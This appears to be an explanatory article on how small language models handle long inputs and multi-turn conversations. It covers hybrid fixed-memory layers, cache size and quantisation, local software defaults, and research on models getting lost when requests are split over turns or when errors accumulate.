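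This is only a correlation. Normalisation could weaken the sinks and separately make distant text harder to find, in which case restoring the sinks would not help. The other measurements are inconclusive. Models with normalisation did put less attention on a fact hidden in a long document, as one would expect if they have trouble finding distant text. But earlier work found that normalisation spreads attention more evenly, while Bertsch and colleagues report the opposite in their models.

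A model can also switch off an unneeded head without a sink. Qwen3.5 can do this with an output gate, which multiplies the result of attention by learned factors between 0 and 1. According to Raschka, such gates reduce sinks and help with long inputs. The OlmPool models had no gates, so query-key normalisation may do less harm in newer models that combine it with gates.

### Layers with a fixed-size memory

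Hybrid models save more memory than sliding windows do. Most of their layers keep no cache at all. In Qwen3.5-9B, each head in these layers instead has a table of 128 by 128 numbers, which it updates with every token. The method is called Gated DeltaNet, and in simplified form the update is

*S*′ = *αS*(*I* − *βkk*ᵀ) + *βvk*ᵀ

Here *S* is the old table, *S*′ the new one, *k* the token's key (scaled to length 1), *v* its value and *I* the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The gate *α* sets how much old content fades, and *β* sets how strongly the new token is written. Both are between 0 and 1. The model reads the table by multiplying it by a query.

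Suppose *α* and *β* are both 1 and the model reads the table immediately after the update, with a query equal to *k*. The first term gives zero, because the update has removed whatever the table held for that key, and the second gives exactly *v*. The new value therefore replaces the old one instead of being added to it, which is the right behaviour when a user says "I'm allergic to peanuts" and later corrects this to cashews.

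The table can hold only a limited number of different things accurately. Each key has 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be completely independent of each other. Beyond that, writing one value disturbs others. A long chat has tens of thousands of tokens, so the table can hold the gist of it but not every detail. Raschka notes that DeltaNet retrieves specific content less precisely than full attention, which is why every fourth layer in these models still has a normal cache.

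Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, put this limit in general terms. They split a text of *L* tokens in half and ask how much information the first half gives about the second, a quantity called mutual information. Using Llama 3.1 405B to estimate it for books and Wikipedia articles, they found that it grows roughly as *L*ᵝ. (This *β* is an exponent of at most 1 and has nothing to do with the one above.) Everything a model knows about the first half when it reaches the second has to pass through its stored state. The state must therefore grow at least as fast:

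size of stored state ≳ *L*ᵝ

Under the L²M condition, a model's state must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text raised to the power *β*. A text 100 times as long therefore needs a state at least 10 times as large if *β* is 0.5, and about 40 times as large if *β* is 0.8. Earlier estimates of *β* run from about 0.5 to 0.95, and Chen and colleagues think the highest is probably too high.

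A full-attention cache grows in proportion to *L*, so it always meets the condition. Hybrids also meet it because their few full-attention layers have a cache that grows with every token. A model made only of fixed-size layers does not meet it unless its developer builds a larger model for longer text. Parameter count would limit how much text such a model can use, but it does not limit the cache in an ordinary transformer (the standard full-attention design).

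Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 models, which have full attention, and Mamba models, which have a fixed-size state. On 4,096-token passages from old books, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted the early tokens about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted the later ones better. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 was worse than a 790-million-parameter Mamba at the start of the passage but matched it by the end.

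These are small models and short texts by current standards. The condition also describes only how the state must grow with text length, so it doesn't establish whether 48 MiB is enough for 100,000 tokens. It is necessary but not sufficient, so Velvet-14B could meet it and still score zero.

### How hybrid models do in practice

Qwen3.5 is the best-known family of small hybrids, and its scores on long documents are high for its size. Later training seems to have contributed more to those scores than the hybrid design. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has the same mix of layers and is larger, but it is older and did no better than Qwen3.5-4B on AA-LCR. It scored less than three points above the 49.0 percent that Qwen lists for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model with full attention in every layer. Still, the results show that a model can drop the cache from three-quarters of its layers and do well.

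*MiniCPM-SALA* (MiniCPM Team, 2026) describes OpenBMB's 9-billion-parameter hybrid model. A quarter of its layers use sparse attention, which stores every token but reads only the parts of the cache that look most relevant. The rest use Lightning Attention, which keeps a simpler kind of fixed-size state. The team built the model by converting a partly trained full-attention model. The conversion and later training took about 2 trillion tokens, a quarter of what training from scratch would have needed.

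They compared it with four other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. NoLiMa, in the last column, is a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. The MRCR column is for the version with two near-identical items instead of eight.

| Model | Design | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | MRCR, 128K | NoLiMa, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-SALA 9B | Hybrid | 92.7 | 89.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 |
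| Nemotron Nano v2 9B | Hybrid | 88.8 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | Hybrid | 56.5 | 36.3 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full attention | 80.5 | 71.7 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Full attention | 70.7 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 3.5 |

The three hybrids include both the highest and the lowest scorers on RULER at 128K, 53 points apart, so a hybrid architecture is a poor predictor of how well a model handles long inputs. The ranking also changes with the test. Ministral is fourth on RULER but first by a wide margin on MRCR.

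The winner's results warrant some caution because its developers ran the tests themselves and had added synthetic training data meant to improve retrieval from long text, which may resemble RULER's tasks. Qwen3-8B was also running at four times its native window. Ministral scored just 3.8 percent on NoLiMa even at 32K tokens, low enough to suggest a problem with the prompt or answer format.

MiniCPM-SALA's score on RULER also held up on texts longer than any the model was trained on. It scored 86.3 percent at one million tokens and 81.6 percent at two million, although its longest training texts had 520,000. The team credits its decision to leave position encoding out of the sparse-attention layers, which means those layers have no unfamiliar distances to process. That is plausible, but the team did not test a version with position encoding.

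The model does well even though it uses query-key normalisation, which did harm in OlmPool. It has output gates, and it trained on 216 billion tokens of text at lengths of 32K to 520K, over four times as much as the longest extension in OlmPool. The savings did not reduce its performance on short tasks much. It averaged 76.5 percent across ten benchmarks of knowledge, code, maths and other skills, compared with 73.5 for Qwen3-8B, though it was six points behind on MMLU-Pro.

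### Compressing the model and the cache

People who run models on their own machines usually quantise them, which means storing each number with fewer bits, most often 4 instead of 16. They can quantise the parameters, the cache or both, but quantising one doesn't shrink the other. At 4 bits, the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B shrink from 15 GiB to about 4 GiB, but a full cache still takes 16 GiB. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve that, and 4 bits would reduce it to about 4 GiB, plus a little for the scaling factors needed to read the numbers back.

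In the MiniCPM team's tests on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, MiniCPM-SALA handled a million tokens. Qwen3-8B ran out of memory at 128K tokens with 16-bit parameters, and at 256K with 4-bit ones. The formula predicts both failures. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so its cache takes 144 KiB per token. At 128K tokens, the cache takes 18 GiB and the 16-bit parameters another 15, slightly more than the card holds. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits frees enough room for that input, but at 256K the cache alone needs 36 GiB.

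Speed differed too. On a larger card, with 256K tokens of input and no compression, Qwen3-8B took 181 seconds to produce its first token and MiniCPM-SALA took 52.

These tests measured time and memory, so they don't show how much accuracy compression loses on long inputs. There is reason to expect some loss, because rounding the numbers shifts attention scores slightly, and on a long input the relevant token may score only narrowly above thousands of others. Good results on short prompts don't rule this out, and OlmPool showed how much short tests can miss. The safest course is to test the compressed model at the length it will have to handle.

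### Default windows in local software

The most common reason for a small model to lose track of text may have nothing to do with the model. Ollama's *Context length*, part of the documentation for a popular program that runs models locally, gives default windows that depend on the graphics card:

| Graphics memory | Default window |
|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4K tokens |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32K |
| 48 GiB or more | 256K |

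Most laptops are in the first row. On these, Qwen3.5-9B starts with a sixty-fourth of the window it was trained for. A 10,000-word report is about 13,000 tokens, so less than a third of it fits, even before the reply takes up any space. With thinking mode on, the reasoning alone could fill the window. Ollama's *FAQ* gives a default of 4,096 tokens without mentioning graphics memory, so users should check the setting on their own machine.

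Docker's *Configuration options* describes similar defaults for a tool that can run a model with either of two engines. The llama.cpp engine normally starts with a window of 4,096 tokens, while vLLM uses the longest window the model was trained for. The same model's window can therefore hold a whole afternoon's chat or only the last few messages, depending on the engine.

Low default context windows prevent crashes, and they make some sense for a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for web search, coding tools and agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). A cache of that size would take almost 8 GiB for Llama and about 2 GiB for Qwen3.5-9B. With Qwen's parameters compressed to roughly 6 GB, the model and a 64,000-token window should fit on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, but Ollama's default for that card is still 4K. The user has to raise it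 with a slider in the app or the OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH setting.

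## Why do models fail when a request is spread over several turns?

A model that can solve a problem stated in one message often fails when the user gives the same information a piece at a time, even if the conversation fills only a small part of its context window. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way and found that scores fell by an average of 39 percent. Small models lost about the same share of their scores as large ones, but started from lower scores. Much of the loss seems to occur because models answer before they have all the facts, then rely too heavily on that answer when the rest arrive.

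### A problem in five pieces

An earlier version of the paper, by Laban and Hayashi (2025), illustrates the method with a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he need to collect 60? He loses 8 an hour, which leaves a gain of 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces, or shards:

1. The question of how long Jay needs to get ready
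2. The reason, a snowball fight with his sister
3. His speed of 20 an hour
4. His target of 60
5. The melting

A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say 3 hours. That is correct given the facts so far, but the melting mentioned later makes the answer wrong.

Each model received every request in three forms:

- In the full condition, one message contains the original request.
- In the concatenated condition, one message lists all the pieces as bullet points. This shows whether the rewording alone does any harm.
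- In the sharded condition, the user reveals at most one piece per turn.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and the conversation so far, and picks the piece that fits best. If the model under test asks how many snowballs Jay wants, for example, the next message can give the target. GPT-4o-mini also checks whether each reply contains an answer, and if it does, the software scores that answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The model under test gets no warning that more details will follow.

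This scoring favours the sharded condition, because the model can answer after every piece and its best answer counts, while in the other two conditions it has one try. Laban and colleagues also checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring disadvantaged the model in less than 2 percent of them.

The experiment used 600 requests of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, tool calls (commands to other software), maths problems, captions for tables and summaries of about 20 documents. Testing 15 models under three conditions, with ten runs of each, produced more than 200,000 conversations. The project's web page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, reports that the paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

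### How much small models lose

The table shows three small models and two large ones. The first two score columns give the share of its full-request score that each model kept, averaged over the tasks. The last two give averages for the four tasks with right or wrong answers (code, databases, tool calls and maths), calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Kept when concatenated (%) | Kept when sharded (%) | Full, four tasks | Sharded, four tasks |
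|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 32.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 86.5 | 50.5 | 52.4 | 24.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.0 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.9 | 61.8 | 94.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.1 | 64.5 | 95.7 | 53.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 kept almost the same share of their full-request performance when requests were sharded, but GPT-4.1 succeeded much more often. On the four tasks, it did better with sharded requests than Llama did with full ones.

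The shares also give equal weight to tasks that a model could barely do even with the full request. Llama scored 13.7 out of 100 on captions with the full request and 13.3 with the sharded one, so it kept 97 percent of an already low score. On the four right-or-wrong tasks alone, Llama kept 55 percent of its score, Gemini 56 percent and GPT-4.1 67 percent. Whether small models get "equally lost" therefore depends partly on how the shares are averaged.

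Llama and OLMo also lost more than the large models from rewording alone. Llama's database score fell from 64.1 to 47.7 when it received the pieces as a list, with nothing left out. Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that the reworded requests were still solvable, so wording that confuses only weaker models could have passed the check. Comparing the sharded scores with the concatenated ones removes the effect of rewording. By that measure, Llama kept 68 percent of its concatenated score, OLMo 58 percent and GPT-4.1 63 percent.

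Window size can't explain most of these losses. The summaries needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and the other tasks usually fewer than 8,000, while Llama's window holds about 128,000. Phi-4 and OLMo were not tested on the summary task because it did not fit in their windows. OLMo's window is only 4,096 tokens, so overflow on the other tasks may account for some of its unusually large loss.

### Aptitude and unreliability

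An average of 60 could mean that a model always solves six problems out of ten, or that it solves every problem six times out of ten. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated three numbers from the ten runs of each request:

- average score = the mean of the ten scores
- aptitude = the 90th percentile, or roughly how well the model does when things go well
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th

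Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in seven of ten runs. Its average is 70, and its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. The last two measures are coarse for tasks with right or wrong answers, because any number of correct runs from two to eight gives the same aptitude and unreliability.

Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by 16 percent between the full and sharded conditions, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. Small models do not fit this description well:

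| Model | Aptitude, full | Aptitude, sharded | Unreliability, full | Unreliability, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 59 | 49 | 56 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 67 | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| Phi-4 | 81 | 70 | 39 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 71 | 14 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 71 | 13 | 50 |

GPT-4.1 was fairly consistent until the request was split over several turns. Llama and OLMo were already inconsistent when the whole request came in one message, and their unreliability had little room to rise because their worst runs scored close to zero. Users of small models can expect uneven results either way.

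Lowering the temperature makes models more consistent, but it helps much less in sharded conversations. With the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7, respectively, when they received the full request at once. Even at zero, models do not always produce the same text, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

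Models can fail this way even in short conversations. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 requests into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole request, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there are at least two. That conclusion fits GPT-4o less well than GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability rose from 45 with two pieces to 56 with eight.

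### Four possible causes

Laban and colleagues propose four causes, based on patterns in the logs. One is that models answer before they have all the details, then build on their wrong answers. In maths and code, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. In the same two cases, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.1 and 39.7, and Phi-4 scored 25.7 and 57.9.

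However, part of this gap may arise because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, every conversation with a correct first answer would fall in the last fifth, even if the model had answered on turn 2.

Models also rely too much on their earlier answers and tend to patch an old answer when they should start again. By the end of a sharded conversation, answers were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to a single message, depending on the task. Even correct programs were 27 percent longer. This suggests that models keep parts of earlier attempts that the user has since made unnecessary, though extra length is only indirect evidence.

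In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn and the summaries had to cite them, so the citations could be used to check whether models neglect the middle turns. In summaries written on turn 8, 20 percent of citations were to documents from that turn and 13 percent to documents from turn 1, but only 8 percent each to documents from turns 2 and 3. An even spread would give 12.5 percent per turn. The pattern resembles the position effects in long documents, and stronger models showed less of it.

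The remaining proposal is that long replies cause failures because they contain more guesses that the model may later mistake for the user's requirements. Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same request, so differences in difficulty don't affect the result. The runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and those with the longest 35.6, but for tool calls the shortest replies did worst. Failure could also cause longer replies. Answers grow with each attempt, so a conversation that keeps going wrong will have longer replies on average than one that ends early with a correct answer.

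### Deleting the model's own replies

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that changed the conversations themselves. The researchers took finished sharded conversations, deleted all the model's earlier replies but kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. The model was apparently Qwen2.5-7B, the main one in their study.

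| Task | With earlier replies | Without them | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8 | 54.5 | 82.2 |
| Maths | 60.2 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| Code | 74.4 | 79.9 | 84.8 |

Deleting the model's own replies recovered more than half of the loss on tool calls and maths, but only about a fifth on database queries. The gain on code was small enough to be chance. These comparisons are rough because the full-request scores come from a separate run with slightly different scoring. The replies therefore seem to cause much of the loss on some tasks, but something else causes the rest.

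Results on translation fit this explanation. When a ten-sentence German document arrived two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. A new sentence rarely makes the translation of an earlier one wrong, so there is little to revise, whereas one new fact in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

In real chats, a model's earlier replies are also less useful than one might expect. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced all the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries and found that the quality of its new replies often held up. About 36 percent of the users' messages made sense without any earlier context. But a request such as "make the second paragraph shorter" needs the earlier reply, so deleting all earlier replies is not a general solution.

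### When the user changes a detail

A model can also act on an outdated fact even when the correct one is available. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in conversations about bookings and similar services. In some conversations, the user changed a detail, such as the area for a hotel.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to read these details from a model's internal state. After the user changed a detail, the classifiers could recover both the old and new versions at the points where the user had mentioned them, with at least 87 percent accuracy. This is expected, because later text can't change what the model computed for earlier tokens. To test whether the old detail caused errors, the researchers took cases where a model had mistakenly used it and blocked attention to where it appeared. This corrected 17 of 28 errors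 by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Blocking attention to unrelated text corrected only 7 to 11 percent.

Size made a large difference to whether models chose the current detail. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue, which determined which of two details applied. The Qwen 7B model got both conversations in a pair right 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time, so the 7B model must usually have picked the same detail whatever the cue. Sharded conversations add details without changing them, which may be one reason size matters less there.

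### Repeating what the user said

Repeating the pieces of a request might help if models lose track of them, and Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the recap condition, the model receives one more message after a sharded conversation ends, saying that its answers were wrong and listing all the pieces again. In the snowball condition, every message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

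| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both methods help, but models still score much higher when they get the whole request in one message. In the recap test, the last message contains the same pieces as the concatenated request, and the model has already had several other chances to answer. GPT-4o-mini still scored 18 points lower than it did with the concatenated request. The main difference is that the failed conversation is still in its context, which again suggests that earlier answers make later ones worse.

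A recap is also hard to use, since no one can tell in advance which message will be the user's last. The snowball method does not have this problem, but it recovered only about a third of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o. It also makes messages longer, so a request split into five pieces of equal length adds up to fifteen pieces by the end.

A warning in the system prompt helped even less. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave out information and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

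"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" advises users to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, and to ask the model to collect them if there are many. The concatenated scores support this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It should help small models too, although Llama and OLMo lost 8 to 14 percent even with a complete list. Checking a list that a small model has written is safer, because any requirement it omits will be missing from the new conversation.

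### Does the model misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree with this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that an early guess is reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and most people prefer an answer to a string of questions. In their view, the trouble starts when the model misinterprets the next message. For example, if the model has answered "3 hours" and the user then mentions the melting, the user means that the answer needs to change, but the model may take the lack of an objection as approval.

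They express this by splitting the chance of a reply *R*, given the conversation *C*, into two parts:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

The sum is over every intention *I* the user might have. *P*(*I* | *C*) is the chance that the model infers *I* from the conversation *C*, and *P*(*R* | *I*) is the chance that it gives the reply *R* once the intention is clear. If a model solves 90 percent of clear requests but identifies the right request only 60 percent of the time, it will succeed about 54 percent of the time, assuming that a misread request never leads to the right answer. Making the model better at maths could raise that to 60 percent at most.

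To test the idea, Liu and colleagues put a step called the mediator between the user and the model. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the model then answers. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples per task. The researchers left these examples out of the test and put the pieces of each request in a logical order, so that a confusing sequence would not add to the errors.

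| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full requests, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for all three models. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the model had not simply forgotten the facts.

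The results don't show which account is right. The mediator clarifies the request, but it also removes the model's earlier replies from the context. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, deleting those replies raised tool-call accuracy from 16.8 to 54.5 percent without any attempt to interpret the user's request. A fairer test would compare the mediator with a plain list of the user's messages, sent to the model in a new conversation.

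Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. That may be true of many real conversations, but in these the user has revealed every piece by the last turn. In the original experiment, models kept 95 percent of their scores on average when they received the same pieces in one message. Training on sharded tasks has also reduced the drop in small models' scores.

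Their stronger point is that the simulated user rarely objects to a wrong assumption, while a real person who reads "3 hours" might say at once that it ignores the melting. Laban and colleagues, however, expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, since real users can be vague or give up. Neither team tested its models with real users.

### Newer models and other small ones

The problem is somewhat smaller in newer large models. Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33 percent instead of 39, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a related study of systems that search for documents before answering, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

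The most useful rerun for small models is by Zheng and colleagues, who used more problems and a different simulated user, though the models date from 2024. On code, databases, tool calls and maths, Qwen2.5-3B kept 66.0 percent of its full-request score when the request was spread over several turns, Qwen2.5-7B kept 66.5 percent and Llama 3.1 8B kept 71.2 percent. The larger Qwen model scored higher in both conditions but kept almost the same share of its score as the smaller one, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

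These averages combine very different results. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 72.8 to 12.0 percent on tool calls but rose from 59.0 to 69.4 percent on code. Zheng and colleagues suggest that short messages can make a program's requirements easier to follow. In the original experiment, Llama kept only 55 percent on the same four kinds of task, and code also explains much of the difference between the two studies. Without code, Llama kept 58 percent in the rerun and 52 percent in the original.

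### Why size matters on MultiChallenge

On MultiChallenge, another test of conversation, larger Qwen3.5 models clearly do better. Qwen reports these scores:

| Qwen3.5 model | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|
| 4B | 49.0 |
| 9B | 54.5 |
| 27B | 60.8 |
| 397B-A17B | 67.6 |

MultiChallenge scores only the final reply in each conversation and tests four abilities. A model may have to keep following an instruction from the first turn, or use a detail the user mentioned earlier, such as a peanut allergy, without a reminder. It may have to revise a text over several versions without mixing them up, or stay consistent with its earlier replies even if the user questions them.

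The test has fewer than 300 conversations, so each score has a standard error of about three points. The gap between the 4B and 9B models could be due to chance, but the 19-point gap between the smallest and largest models in the table is too large for that.

This doesn't contradict the results for sharded conversations. MultiChallenge has no single-message version of each task, so its scores combine general ability with skill at conversation. Large models also score higher on sharded conversations before those scores are divided by the full-request scores. The earlier turns in MultiChallenge are written in advance, so a model does not have to recover from its own bad guesses. The test may therefore miss much of the damage found in the experiments with deleted replies.

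Factors other than size also affect MultiChallenge scores. Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than two older and much larger models, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking (51.3 percent) and gpt-oss-120b (45.3 percent).

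## What happens over dozens of turns?

Errors add up over a long conversation, even when each turn is easy and the whole transcript fits in the window. Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in most conversations on a task that only requires keeping a running total. Larger models complete more turns before making a mistake, but models of every size running without a thinking mode make more errors once the transcript contains earlier ones. Models also follow instructions from the start of a conversation less closely as it goes on.

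### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that it gets *t* steps right in a row is *p*ᵗ. The run length with a 50 percent chance of no mistake is therefore

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

If a model's accuracy is the same at every step, it has a 50 percent chance of completing about 14 steps without an error at 95 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles this run length. Two models that score 98 and 99 percent on single questions look almost the same, but the first would reach the 50 percent mark after about 34 steps and the second after 69.

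The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Real conversations can break all of these assumptions. For example, a user may point out an error, or the task may get harder as the transcript grows.

### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how many turns models can go before failing, using a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds its number to the running total. If the user sends "alarm" (88), then "coach" (−31), then "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The model must reply with only the total and no written reasoning.

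The researchers ran 100 of these conversations with each of seven models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. In both families, the larger models still went much longer without a mistake, but the share of Qwen3-32B's conversations with no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with about 95 percent accuracy per turn would do the same. At 99 percent accuracy, the share would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

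Models were almost perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when each was a separate task, even over many turns. When the user sent the numbers directly, so that the model only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell faster when the model also had to look up each number. Models therefore seem to have difficulty keeping a total up to date while doing something else. They face a similar task in a chat where the user keeps changing a budget.

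Some of the smaller models' errors were only in format. Qwen3-8B often wrote out a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" when the instructions allowed only the total, and the software marked this wrong. Sinha and colleagues report that such errors were uncommon in most of the other models, so they don't explain why larger models did better overall.

The explanation is less clear. The researchers suggest that a large model may have several internal circuits for the same job, which average out each other's errors. They tried to imitate this by sampling several replies from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one, but this helped only slightly.

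### Is it the length or the earlier mistakes?

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversations went on. The cause could be the longer transcript or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

When the history was error-free, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Larger models did better in this condition, and several with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

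The very large models also became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose, and the paper suggests that the effect may grow with size, though a model that is almost perfect with a correct history also has more accuracy to lose. A likely reason for the drop is that training teaches models to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. This helps when the text contains good examples, but a transcript full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

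Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because the history contains no mistakes before then. The 15-turn result for Qwen3-32B therefore comes from ordinary errors and perhaps from length. Eliminating self-conditioning would reduce later errors but would not delay the first.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models over 36 turns of radio dialogue, using either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. Averaged over all prompts, a correct history did not significantly improve how closely the replies matched real transmissions in sequence. Under one overly detailed prompt, however, the models began to reply with bare acknowledgements, and each one made the next more likely. Supplying the correct history prevented this. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tests whether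 models keep to the time period under discussion. When models relied on their own earlier answers, accuracy on the last question fell quickly in longer conversations. With correct earlier answers, extra turns helped up to a point.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases in which earlier errors led to more. They found signs of this in about 48 percent of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 20 percent on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These are rough estimates, because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of judgement.

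### Thinking mode and shorter histories

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models' extra training rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts afresh each time. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

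Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still did worse after errors, although this test is harder to interpret because it used artificial reasoning in the history. When the history contained no reasoning, models told to reason step by step stopped doing so after a few turns.

Writing out their reasoning does not make small models as reliable as large ones. When the user sent two words per turn instead of one, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models could do the task, but only if they wrote out their reasoning. With ten words per turn, even models that did so made more mistakes, and the larger ones again lasted longer.

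Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when the software kept only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it kept, the better the model did. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of the latest message in an ordinary chat.

Telling models to check their previous total before continuing worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

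### Why do reasoning models still get lost?

These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning models also do much worse when a request arrives in pieces, because the tasks differ in how much of the necessary information the model has when it answers. In the running-total task, it has the dictionary and all the words so far, so it can work out the correct answer at every turn without using its earlier replies. In a sharded conversation, a model that answers early has to guess the missing facts, and more reasoning can't recover them.

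By the last turn, the model has all the information it needs, but its early guesses are still in the transcript. An earlier solution is harder to ignore than a bare number because it includes assumptions and working that look like a reasonable place to start. Huang and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, on sharded maths problems. Removing the models' earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy. Thinking mode can therefore help a model ignore a list of wrong totals but still leave it vulnerable to its own wrong solution.

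Huang and colleagues also looked for this problem in real chats. Another model judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14 percent, had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used a different method, and the new code kept a setting from the old one. When the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found the problem in any of them. That is partly inevitable, since a model can't carry over text that is gone, but it rules out length as the main cause.

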